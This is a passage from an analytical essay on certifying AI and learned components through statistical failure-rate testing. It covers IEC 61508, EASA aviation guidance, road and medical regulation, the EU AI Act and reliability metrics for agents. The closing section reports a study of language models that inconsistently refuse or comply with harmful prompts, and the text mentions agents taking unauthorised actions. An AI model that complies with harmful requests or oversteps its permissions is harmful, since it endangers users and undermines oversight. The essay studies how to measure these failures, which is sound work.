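The standard does not assign a level to any particular use, so someone still has to decide how often a fatal overflow is tolerable. A SIL is also not a measured failure rate. IEC accepts that engineers can predict rates only for hardware failures. They have to use judgement for systematic failures, which have a definite cause in the design and recur until someone changes the design. The 2025 draft states that nobody can generally quantify the probability of systematic failures, but it still lets a manufacturer who has met all the requirements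 claim the target rate. A SIL 3 certificate for a program is therefore evidence of careful development, but possibly nobody has measured how often the program fails.

Nearly every failure of a locked classifier is systematic, because the classifier misjudges the same image every time. Its failure rate can still be measured, because the images it receives vary. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a network's error rate, weighted by how often each input occurs, is equivalent to the standard's probability of failure on demand. Random tests of a learned component can therefore measure something that the standard otherwise leaves to judgement, at least down to the lowest failure rates that testing can establish.

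Aviation's limit on catastrophic failures is far below those rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives it as one per billion flight hours and attributes it to the US regulator. If the runway finder in the first table made one approach every two flight hours and erred at its bound of 1 in 10,000, it would give a wrong position once every 20,000 hours. If an uncorrected error would be catastrophic, the second position source would have to catch all but one error in 50,000 to meet the limit. A finder that was 99% accurate would err every 200 hours.

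Standards bodies have so far added new ways for AI systems to meet these targets, but no new numerical targets. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safeguards around AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps to design safety functions. It classifies AI technology by how far existing safety standards can apply to it, and compares only qualitatively the risks of using each class in different roles. Under the 2025 draft of IEC 61508, class I software can follow the standard as it stands, while class II software must also meet the requirements of a new specification, TS 22440. The draft does not cover class III software and applies SILs only to the hardware that runs it.

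TS 22440 is meant to turn the advice of TR 5469 into requirements. The German standards institute DIN's project page *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part of TS 22440 as a companion to existing safety standards, so a class II function would keep its target under IEC 61508. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition applies.

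### From the system to the component

A target applies to a whole system, and engineers have to divide it among the parts. Take a driverless forklift that has to stop for someone about ten times an hour. Its owner tolerates one collision in a million hours, the strict end of SIL 1. A neural network looks for people in camera images, and a monitor, in this case a laser scanner that cuts the motor when anything comes too close, catches 99% of the network's misses. Then

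collisions per hour = demands per hour × share the network misses × share of those the monitor misses

If p is the network's miss rate, then 1/1,000,000 = 10 × p × 0.01, so p = 1/100,000. Supporting a claim of that rate takes about 300,000 tests with no failures, by the zero-failure rule (three divided by the claimed rate).

| Misses that the monitor catches | Network may miss | Clean tests needed |
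|---|---|---|
| none | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 90% | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

This gives the network and its monitor the whole budget. If the brakes and other parts may use up half of it, the network needs twice as many tests.

A person is an unreliable monitor. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant typically fails to take the right action one time in ten, and one time in 100 at best. With a human supervisor who fails one time in ten, the forklift's network would still need to pass 3 million tests without a failure.

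The monitor's 99% needs evidence too. Supporting it with 95% confidence requires the scanner to catch 299 of the network's misses without letting one through. But a network that misses one person in 100,000 takes about 30 million demands to produce 299 misses, and with that many tests the developer would not have needed the monitor's help. In practice, testers provoke misses, for example by dimming the lights, and assume that the scanner catches natural misses equally well. They also have to allow for uncertainty in both figures, because two bounds with 95% confidence each guarantee only 90% confidence for the pair. For 95% overall, each bound needs 97.5%, which takes about 369,000 clean tests of the network and 368 caught misses.

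The assumption about natural misses is risky because the same conditions can make both the network and the scanner fail. Suppose the scanner catches 99.9% of the network's ordinary misses, but a tenth of all the network's misses happen in thick dust, where the scanner catches only half. The scanner's overall catch rate is then 94.9%, and the network must pass 1.5 million tests without a miss instead of 300,000.

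IEC lets engineers treat safeguards as independent only if they work in different ways, use different types of equipment, share no parts or services whose failure could disable them all, share no operating, maintenance or test procedures, and are physically separate. Otherwise, the engineers must show by analysis that joint failures are rare enough. Two neural networks that use the same camera would fail several of these conditions. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

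A monitor can be too strict. Bensalem and colleagues note that a monitor that warned about every input would make any network safe but useless. If a forklift's scanner stops it for no reason every few minutes, someone in the warehouse will eventually switch the scanner off.

### From a passed suite to an acceptable use

Suppose that the network has passed all 300,000 tests. To conclude that the forklift is acceptable in the warehouse, its owner needs six more premises:

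1. The tests resemble real use.
2. The test oracle judged them correctly.
3. The tests are independent of each other.
4. The system in the warehouse is the one that passed.
5. The failures that the testers counted include the harms that matter.
6. The target rate is acceptable.

The 95% confidence in the test result does not account for doubt about any of these six premises. If an assessor were 95% sure of each premise and the doubts were independent, the chance that all six were true would be 74%.

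Deploying a system can make realistic tests unrealistic by changing how people behave around it. Workers who notice that the forklift always stops may begin stepping out closer in front of it than anyone did in the test recordings. Better sampling cannot solve this, because these encounters do not occur until the forklift is in use. A trial with a few slow vehicles and a person on board can at least reveal the change.

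An oracle may miss the same cases as the system. If people label the images, they may overlook a worker in deep shadow whom the network also overlooks, and the test will record "nobody there" as correct. The passing results could include any number of such cases. Testers need to get the truth from a different source, such as position tags worn by the workers or, for the tuberculosis test, laboratory cultures.

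Independence is hardest to defend for simulated tests. If the simulator makes safety vests look brighter than they are, every simulated worker is easier to see than a real one, and another million tests will contain the same error. Comparison with real recordings helps, but 3,000 recordings without a miss can rule out only miss rates above one in 1,000, which is a hundred times the claimed rate.

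Pan and colleagues insist that evidence supports only the exact configuration testers measured. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single part seems to have failed. Testing the model alone would not have exposed the problem. But taken literally, their rule would invalidate most claims on the first day, because lenses get dirty and document stores change. A workable claim lists the changes under which it still holds, and the test suite includes those changes. Any other change requires new tests of the parts it affects.

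Testers may also have counted the wrong failures. If they count only collisions, they will miss a forklift that brakes so sharply that its load falls on a bystander. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues want privacy breaches, unauthorised actions and unsafe use of tools to count as failures, even when the final output is correct. Testers can't list every harm in advance, but they can start with accident reports from similar machines and state which harms their claim leaves out.

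The target itself may be too lenient. Even at one collision per million hours, 1,000 such forklifts running 4,000 hours a year each would hit four people a year. The owner saves on wages while the warehouse staff bear the risk, and an owner who sets the target can choose one that the product already meets.

### A certificate in two stages

Levy and Perl propose a certification procedure that would take that choice away from owners and developers. In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it must hold. In the second, a statistical test computes an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system is certified only if the bound is within the limit. The system must be tested again after a significant update.

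They argue that engineering cannot determine the limit, just as it cannot determine a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. If an authority publishes the limit in advance, the people affected can contest it. Another laboratory can repeat the test and refute the certificate, which it could not do with a file that only documents how the developer worked. These are good reasons for separating the two decisions, and they hold whichever statistical test the second stage uses.

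Levy and Perl's own choice is RoMA, whose weaknesses at very low failure rates are severe. Their emergency braking example has no test data. It divides the hourly target among glare, lens damage and sensor noise:

Σᵢ (how often cause i occurs) × (failure rate under cause i) ≤ target

The sum leaves out combinations of problems, and low sun on a scratched lens may be far worse than either alone. The units also differ, since the target is a rate per hour while RoMA estimates the share of altered images that the network gets wrong. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. The authority would have to specify how many missed images in a row count as a failure.

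When the scores do not fit the bell curve that RoMA assumes, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the domain until they do, for example by certifying a language model for synonyms instead of typing errors. But users will make typing errors whether or not the certificate covers them, so it would be better to keep the domain and use a different test, such as the exact binomial bound.

Any certificate that sets a single limit on the failure rate also treats all failures alike, even though a few may do most of the harm. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for AI agents for this reason, since an agent could behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm in the other 1%. But their separate safety score has a similar problem. It multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations, with low severity counted as 0.25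 and high severity as 1, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent with high-severity violations in 1%. Hardly anyone would consider the two equally safe if the high-severity violations were deletions of customers' data.

An authority can set a separate limit for each class of severity. This works if something bounds the damage from one failure, as the forklift's weight and speed do. It works much less well for an agent with access to a company's whole network, whose worst failure could be thousands of times worse than any that testers have seen. Restricting the agent's access would probably improve safety more than measuring its failure rate more precisely.

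Numbers can also imply more knowledge than anyone has. Suppose that simulated tests support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, but an assessor sees a one in 1,000 chance that the simulator is badly wrong and the system would fail once in 100 hours. The expected rate is then at least one failure in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the certified figure, and more simulated tests would not improve it. However, the assessor could work this out only because the claim stated a rate and an assumption. The same weakness would be harder to see in a claim that the system is "acceptably safe". Nobody should certify a failure rate lower than the doubts about the assumptions allow.

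A failure rate cannot capture some harms. A lending system may refuse one group of applicants twice as often as another without any single refusal being clearly wrong. Attackers choose their inputs instead of drawing them at random, so their success rate depends on their effort. Levy and Perl leave fairness, explainability and deliberate attacks out of their certificate. Regulators would need other rules for these, and a buyer should not read the certificate as approval of the use as a whole. The two-stage procedure suits systems like the forklift, where people can count the failures, the worst accident is limited in severity, and a feasible amount of testing can verify the reliability target.

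### When the evidence falls short

If the forklift's developer can run only 30,000 tests and finds no misses, the results support a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000. With the 99% monitor, the upper bound on the collision rate is one per 100,000 hours, ten times the target.

Narrowing the domain to the back aisles could close the gap. The forklift meets one person an hour there instead of ten, which would reduce the collision rate to exactly the target. But only tests that represent those aisles still count. If these make up 60% of the sample, 18,000 remain, and the bound is one collision in 600,000 hours. The developer needs another 12,000 clean tests from the back aisles. The developer also has to keep the forklift in those aisles, and a locked gate is more dependable for this than a second neural network.

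Adding a safeguard is often cheaper than adding tests. When the planned parts cannot reduce risk as much as required, IEC requires engineers to change the architecture and divide the target again. A pressure-sensitive bumper that prevented injury in 90% of the cases that the scanner missed would supply the missing factor of ten, if dust and darkness did not affect it. IEC also notes that a simpler technology may work as well as a complex one. A lower top speed would make a collision less severe and might justify a less demanding target.

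The developer can also weaken the claim to one collision in 100,000 hours. This is honest, but it does not make the forklift safer, so whoever set the target has to agree. Keeping the original figure and lowering the confidence would be worse, because the same 30,000 tests support a miss rate of 1 in 100,000 with only 26% confidence. It makes more sense to also change the use, so that a person drives and the network only gives warnings.

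If none of this is enough, the forklift should not run without a driver. The developer can still collect evidence by having a person drive while the network records what it would have done. At ten encounters an hour, the remaining 270,000 tests would take 27,000 hours, or about nine months for ten forklifts that each run ten hours a day. If the developer's plan allows for one miss during the trial, the total required rises from 300,000 tests to about 474,000, and the trial takes nearly 15 months.

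## What aviation, road, medical and EU rules require

Levy and Perl want a public authority to fix a maximum failure rate and a statistical test to check it. Regulators rarely divide the work that way. They usually prescribe the kind of evidence a developer must produce, let the developer propose the number, and then accept or reject the result. Four regimes compare as follows in late 2026:

| | Aviation (EU) | Road vehicles | Medical tests (US) | EU AI Act |
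|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the risk level | The applicant, from a hazard analysis that the regulator reviews | The manufacturer, while authorities decide where cars may drive | The regulator, by class of device | The law, through lists of uses and products |
| Coverage demanded | The whole operational design domain (ODD) | Driving scenarios, including a search for unknown ones | The intended patients, users and equipment | Data that represent the intended purpose |
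| Fixed number | Per flight hour for a failure's effect, none for the learned component | Limits for certain manoeuvres, no general failure rate | Set for each trial | None |
| Who checks | EASA | An approval authority, or the manufacturer itself under US federal rules | The FDA, before sale | Usually the provider, sometimes an independent body |

### Failure rates in aviation

Aviation regulators have traditionally not asked for software failure rates. In a concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2, March 2024), EASA explains that safety assessments treat only hardware as subject to random failure and rely on development assurance for software. Development assurance is a set of prescribed development and checking activities that grows with the possible harm. Its levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety.

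If the safety assessment of a learned component is quantitative, EASA also expects the applicant's performance metrics to give a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode. For example, a camera system that detects runways might report a runway in the wrong place or miss it, and the applicant would need a separate estimate for each failure.

The concept paper is not binding, but EASA can apply it to individual certification projects. Under the paper, EASA will not at first accept learned components at levels A or B. If the component learned from unlabelled data, the highest level it will accept is D. EASA set these limits because it has little operational experience to go on and because methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives do not exist yet.

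The limit also happens to keep learned components roughly within the failure rates that testing can support. Level C usually corresponds to a "major" failure, which EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes allows about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the zero-failure rule, 300,000 hours without a failure would support that rate, and a hundred simulators could run them in 125 days. A "hazardous" failure, usually level B, is allowed about once in ten million hours. Supporting that rate would take 30 million hours without a failure, or about 34 years on the same simulators.

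A large enough representative sample is the right kind of evidence for a target of one major failure in 100,000 hours, because that target does not require correct behaviour everywhere. No finite test set can certify correct behaviour over a large input space, however, which is why Christensen and colleagues hold that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives. Those objectives do include stability and robustness throughout the operational design domain (ODD).

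### What EASA means by completeness

Two of EASA's objectives concern coverage directly. Under objective DM-08, the applicant reassesses the ODD and confirms that the test data cover all of it, "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Under LM-16, the applicant confirms that the tests of the trained model are complete. This includes checking that the tests covered every requirement, that the performance tests covered every pair of ODD parameters, and that the tests of whether small disturbances upset the output covered the whole ODD.

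The rule about pairs resembles pairwise coverage in combinatorial testing, and it can also miss failures that need three conditions at once. It does not specify how finely to divide each parameter, which affects how many tests are needed. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, so there are 1,125 pairs of values to test with five bins per parameter and 112,500 with 50 bins.

Stefani and colleagues interpret completeness much more strictly in their VerticalCAS study, which requires a test for every remaining combination of bins. But they note that EASA has not determined how an applicant should demonstrate the "necessary level". The closest precedent they found is a report by EASA and Collins Aerospace, which divides the ODD into subspaces and checks that each contains enough examples. Its case study used only two properties, the mission pattern and the operating environment, and the team judged the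 result by looking at a plot.

The concept paper suggests several methods but doesn't require any of them. One is to divide the ODD into boxes and count the data points in each. Another is principal component analysis, which reduces each data point to two or three numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible, so that engineers can plot the data and look for gaps. EASA cites MLEAP, a research project it supported, for the view that each case needs its own assessment, using several methods and much expert judgement.

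Some of this advice pulls in opposite directions. EASA expects the points in such a plot to be spread evenly and suggests thinning out dense clusters. It also wants the data to follow the distribution of real use, in which ordinary conditions are bound to form dense clusters. Suppose fog occurs on 5% of landings, and a test set of 1,000 landings includes 80 in fog so that engineers can study it properly. A chi-square test, one of the methods EASA lists, compares the expected counts with the actual ones:

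(80 − 50)² ÷ 50 + (920 − 950)² ÷ 950 = 18.9

A representative sample would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so this test set clearly fails. It can still give the right overall failure rate if the applicant weights the foggy landings by their real frequency. An applicant would do well to agree on this weighting with EASA beforehand, or keep separate test sets for the two purposes. EASA recommends setting the requirements for these checks before choosing a method, so that nobody picks a method because it gives a good result.

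### Bounds on performance in use

Objective LM-04 requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds". These limit how much worse a model may perform in use than it did during development. One classical bound depends on the number of training examples, N, and on a measure of the model's flexibility called the VC dimension, d:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ N]

Here δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. Keeping the gap below one percentage point with δ at 5% takes about 1.3 million examples for a very simple model with d = 10, and about 124 billion for a model with d = 1 million. EASA concedes that such bounds are often useless for large neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data.

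In the meantime it suggests bounds from the testing phase, such as the exact binomial bound, which do not depend on the model's complexity but require a large separate test set. In practice, an objective that sounds like learning theory can amount to counting failures on enough new cases.

EASA warns that developers who correct the data or the training after seeing the test results may invalidate the test set and need a new one. It prefers real test data supplemented with synthetic data, for example at the edge of the conditions in which the aircraft can fly. It makes an exception for networks, such as VerticalCAS, that imitate an existing model, because a high-fidelity model can supply all their test data.

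The applicant chooses the acceptable level for each metric. EASA's general standard is that the AI system must not create more risk than an equivalent conventional one. This works for a network that replaces a lookup table, but it is less helpful for a function that no conventional system has performed, because the applicant and EASA must first agree on a comparison.

A claim about the ODD also does not cover an aircraft that leaves it. The concept paper therefore calls for a monitor to detect inputs from outside the ODD, and for the rest of the system to stay safe when that happens. A monitor can easily check an altitude against its limits, but recognising that a camera image is unlike anything in the ODD is much harder and usually requires another statistical model with its own error rate.

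### The aviation rules still in draft

EASA began to turn this guidance into formal rules on 10 November 2025 with a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU AI Act. The agency, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, says the proposal classifies systems by how much authority they have and adjusts the assurance requirements to their effect on safety. It also initially limits how critical an AI system may be, and bars safety-related systems from learning in operation.

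The proposal is general, and a second one is meant to connect it to the existing rules for each part of aviation. EASA planned to issue the second proposal in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) still listed only the first among its recent work.

Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026, and the consultation ended on 12 August. EASA (2026) says this issue adds reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

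The draft may also change how EASA decides the level of evidence required. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), certification has so far considered only what happens when a system fails. Under the proposal, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. An EASA board would decide whether to grant the reduction, which would not be available for the most catastrophic failures. Developers could collect evidence by running the system alongside normal flights in "shadow operations".

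There is a good argument for this, because keeping a warning system off aircraft for lack of evidence leads to more deaths if the system would have prevented ten accidents and caused one. But the benefit is also a claim about rare events, so it needs as much scrutiny as the failure rate. Otherwise an applicant could use a weakly supported benefit to excuse a weakly supported failure rate. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI on board aircraft should meet the same certification standards as any other system.

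The main industry standard is also late, so for now an applicant has to negotiate from a concept paper. SAE International, an American engineering body, and EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation electronics, are jointly preparing the standard as ARP6983 and ED-324. It covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. *WG-114*, the EUROCAE working group's page, still lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and use cases are due in mid-2027.

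### Scenarios for road vehicles

A driverless car can crash without any part having broken. Its camera may work properly while the classifier fails to recognise a person carrying a mattress. ISO 21448 (2022), the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such cases. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers use analysis, simulation and road driving to try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to find the unknown ones.

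Under the standard, manufacturers are expected to justify a criterion for acceptable risk and derive a testing target from it. They can compare the system with human drivers, for instance, but the standard does not set a single failure rate for all manufacturers.

ISO 34502 (2022) gives a framework for choosing scenarios for automated driving on motorways and similar roads. It groups the causes of danger by the part of driving they disturb. Low sun disturbs perception, another car cutting in disturbs planning, and a gust of wind disturbs control. The tester varies the details of each scenario, such as the speed and distance of the other car. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the learned components, including their data and safety requirements, and again leaves the targets to the developer.

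This resembles EASA's approach but uses scenarios instead of combinations of ODD parameters. Scenarios suit traffic better because they include the order of events, but nobody can list them all. PRISSMA, a French project on testing autonomous mobility systems, recommends writing coverage plans alongside the metrics and test facilities. Such a plan can show how much of a scenario catalogue the tests exercised, but not how much is missing from the catalogue.

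UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, does fix some numbers. It covers cars that drive themselves in lane on motorways. If a slower vehicle cuts in, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > relative speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The first term is the time to collision at which immediate braking at 6 m/s² would only just avoid contact, and the second allows for a delay. If the automated car is approaching at 10 m/s (36 km/h), the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The rule therefore requires the car to avoid the collision if the gap is 20 metres, but not if it is 8 metres.

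A rule like this defines which crashes count as failures, a question ISO 21448 leaves open. But it limits behaviour in a scenario and does not set a failure rate. A car that handled 99 cut-ins out of 100 would probably pass a handful of track tests but would break the rule regularly on a busy motorway. The UN has also developed a wider regulation for automated driving. It relies on a safety case from the manufacturer, with audits, tests and monitoring once vehicles are in use, because no set of formulas could cover city traffic.

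In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. A company whose design doesn't comply, such as a car without a steering wheel, can ask for an exemption. A notice in the Federal Register lists the possible grounds, including an overall level of safety "at least equal" to that of nonexempt vehicles. This ground requires a comparison but sets no fixed rate. The amount of evidence needed depends on whether the company compares injuries or deaths. Waymo's mileage, for example, is ample for comparing injuries but still limited for comparing deaths.

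### California and the Waymo freeway case

States can decide where driverless vehicles operate. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' draft rules, *Second Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.8*, require a permit for deployment and provide a separate application for changing the conditions of operation. The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that heavy autonomous trucks may not use local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, except to reach their operational design domain by a direct route.

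On 11 November 2026, California narrowed the domain of Waymo's existing driverless service by barring its cars from freeways, Fortune reported. The ban came after several cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

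These events caused no injuries, so they would barely change Waymo's injury-crash rate, and an authority that looked only at that rate would have had no reason to act. But the events exposed a condition that the cars handled badly several times, and in which workers might be standing on the road. An average over 270 million miles is the wrong statistic for such a condition, just as an average over all weather is the wrong one for fog at dusk.

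Barring the car from freeways was an imprecise remedy, because the problem was closures, which city streets also have. But an authority can enforce a freeway ban immediately, because the car's software can detect and other people can see whether the car is on a freeway. A ban on driving through "unusual closures" would depend on the car's ability to recognize them, which had failed.

To regain permission to drive on freeways, a company in this position could test its cars directly on closures, varying the cones, signs, lighting and position of police cars. About 300 representative closures without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is below 1% per closure, and 3,000 would support 0.1%. The authority would still have to decide which rate is low enough, which depends on how often the cars meet closures and how many people work in them.

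### A medical trial with pass marks

Medicine comes closest to the two-stage certificate. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can blind people with diabetes. It determines whether the patient needs to see a specialist, without a doctor interpreting the images.

Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices*, set the pass marks in advance. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, had to exceed 85%. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears, had to exceed 82.5%. They enrolled 900 people at ten primary care clinics, where existing staff took the retinal photographs after brief training. An independent reading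 centre supplied the reference diagnoses from more detailed images.

Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. The software detected 173 of them (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%). The trial had recruited extra people at high risk to have enough cases. After correcting for this, Abràmoff and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The software gave a result for 96.1% of the people it should have been able to assess. This matters because a test that gives no result for difficult eyes could look more accurate than it is.

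Both results passed, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity was above the 85% pass mark. The trial would have needed roughly 890 people with the disease, instead of 198, for the lower end of the interval to reach 85% at the same observed sensitivity.

The FDA's decision also created a device class, with binding requirements for later products of the same type. Developers have to report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values (how often a positive or negative result is right), each with a confidence interval. The class rules do not set a required sensitivity. Developers also have to test under the expected conditions of use and measure how much the results vary with the camera and its operator. They may not treat several samples from one patient as independent without justification.

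The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software gives similar advice for devices in general. It recommends test data that are separate from the training data and represent the intended patients, with results for relevant subgroups. Such guidance is not binding, but the FDA reviews the evidence for most new devices of this kind before they go on sale, so a company that ignores it needs a good alternative.

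### Why 85% can be enough

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people with diabetes have retinopathy that needs treatment, and that half of all patients never see an eye specialist. Even if specialists never made a mistake, they would find only 50 cases. A test with 85% sensitivity that every patient takes at a routine appointment would find 85. With a specificity of 82.5%, the test would also send about 158 people without the disease for a specialist visit that takes an afternoon and causes some worry.

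The disease also usually develops slowly, so a later test can catch someone whom this year's test missed. However, locked software may misjudge the same eye in the same way every year, so two tests may leave more cases undetected than the roughly 2% expected if their misses were independent.

Flight control differs on all these points. A landing function that worked on 85% of approaches would fail on about one in seven, and a failed landing can't be put right a year later, as a missed diagnosis might be at the next eye test. To bring dangerous failures down to one in 100,000 approaches, a backup would have to catch all but one in 15,000 of the failures. If the airline had a backup that reliable, it might as well use it for every landing. Existing systems and pilots already land aircraft safely almost every time, whereas the realistic alternative to the eye test was often no examination at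 all.

The 85% pass mark is set for a particular use, just as an aviation target is set for a particular failure, and it would be wrong in other medical settings too. If specialists already examined everyone, replacing them with a test that misses 15% of cases could do harm. And a patient who skips the specialist for years because of a negative result loses the benefit of repeated testing.

### The EU AI Act

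The AI Act regulates AI across sectors and reserves its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's credit, and others because they are safety components of regulated products. For aircraft, road vehicles and railways, the Act mostly works through each sector's own law instead of applying its technical requirements directly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law for this purpose, which is why EASA is writing its own rules.

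Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metric in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires them to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand and suited to the system's intended purpose. Article 10 requires the test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

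The Act thus requires providers to declare an accuracy figure but does not set what it must be. A single figure would be hard to set in a law that covers both exam marking and medical devices. But Article 15 also does not require providers to state a sample size or confidence level with the declared accuracy. A provider could declare that a recruitment tool is "90% accurate" after 50 tests or after 50,000. With 45 correct answers out of 50, the exact binomial upper bound on the error rate is about 20%, double the 10% implied by the declared accuracy.

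Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in such details. These are European standards that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is called a presumption of conformity. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that proves compliance another way has to make the whole argument itself. International process standards such as ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 do not carry a presumption of conformity on their own.

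The draft standard prEN 18229-2 is meant to cover Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists September 2025 as the start of the project and January 2027 as the date of the German draft edition. DIN also describes the standard as not specific to any sector, which makes a universal accuracy threshold unlikely. The standard can confer a presumption of conformity only after the European standards bodies adopt the final text and the Commission publishes its reference.

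The delay was one reason for the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that postponed the high-risk requirements. Their start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. That leaves less than a year between the German draft and the first deadline.

For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, and market surveillance authorities can check it later. An independent "notified body" must assess some biometric systems unless the provider has applied harmonised standards in full. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for the product. So a recruitment tool may reach the market with a threshold that its provider chose, tested and approved, whereas an aircraft component with the same error rate would first need EASA's approval. A buyer of the recruitment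 tool should ask how many applications the declared accuracy is based on, and whose they were.

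## Reliability testing of language models and agents

Aviation and medical regulators expect a developer to describe the conditions in which people will use a system. These conditions are hard to describe for a language model, because users can type anything into it. They are even harder to describe for an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, because an agent also has to handle whatever web pages, files and error messages it encounters.

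A reliability claim needs a definition of failure, an operational profile and an operational design domain (ODD), but Rabanser and colleagues point out that all three are poorly defined for agents. For example, if an airline's AI customer service agent refunds the right amount without checking the customer's identity, people can disagree about whether it failed. Nobody can list all the requests the agent will receive, and its working conditions change whenever the airline updates its database or refund policy. No agreed ODD exists for such an agent, so each tester has to define one.

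Small error rates add up over long tasks. If a task takes 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes only about 37% of tasks, assuming errors are independent and it never corrects them. To complete 99% of tasks, it could make only about one error in 10,000 steps. Real agents sometimes notice and undo their mistakes, and a wrong date in step 3 can spoil every later step. Testers therefore can't calculate the success rate for whole tasks from the success rate for single steps, and have to run whole tasks to measure it.

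### Succeeding several times in a row

Most agent benchmarks report the share of tasks that an agent completes in one run. The airline's agent will meet the same kind of request thousands of times, and it may succeed on one occasion and fail on the next. If it succeeds at a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds k times in a row is

pass^k = pᵏ

With p = 90% and k = 8, this is 0.9⁸, or 43%. (A measure with a similar name, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which here is 99.999999%. It suits a programmer who can check eight attempts and keep one that works, but an airline customer gets only one decision.)

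An average success rate of 90% over many tasks does not determine pass^8, the average chance that an agent completes a task eight times in a row. Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time at each of 100 tasks, while agent B always completes 90 of them and always fails the other ten. Both score about 90% with one run per task, so only repeated runs can distinguish them. Pass^8 is 43% for A and 90% for B. B is also easier to use safely, because once the operator knows which tasks B fails, employees can handle those.

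To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate for the task is

C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

This estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 8, 9 of the 45 possible groups contain only successes, so the estimate is 20%. A tenth success would have raised it to 100%. The estimate for a single task is therefore very rough, but the errors average out over many tasks.

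### Repeated safety tests

A chatbot may also refuse a harmful request on one attempt and comply on another. A language model usually chooses each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, five at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts had answers with different labels.

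For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen calculated how often the majority label from fewer runs matched the majority label from all 20. A single run matched it 92.5% of the time, three runs 95.1% and ten runs 97.8%. At temperature 0, a single run matched the majority of the five runs at that temperature 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1.

Some of the variation came from the judge. At temperature 0, another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave the same answer all five times to 154 of the prompts, but the judge labelled the identical answers inconsistently for nine of them. Larsen did not test larger models, which may be more or less stable.

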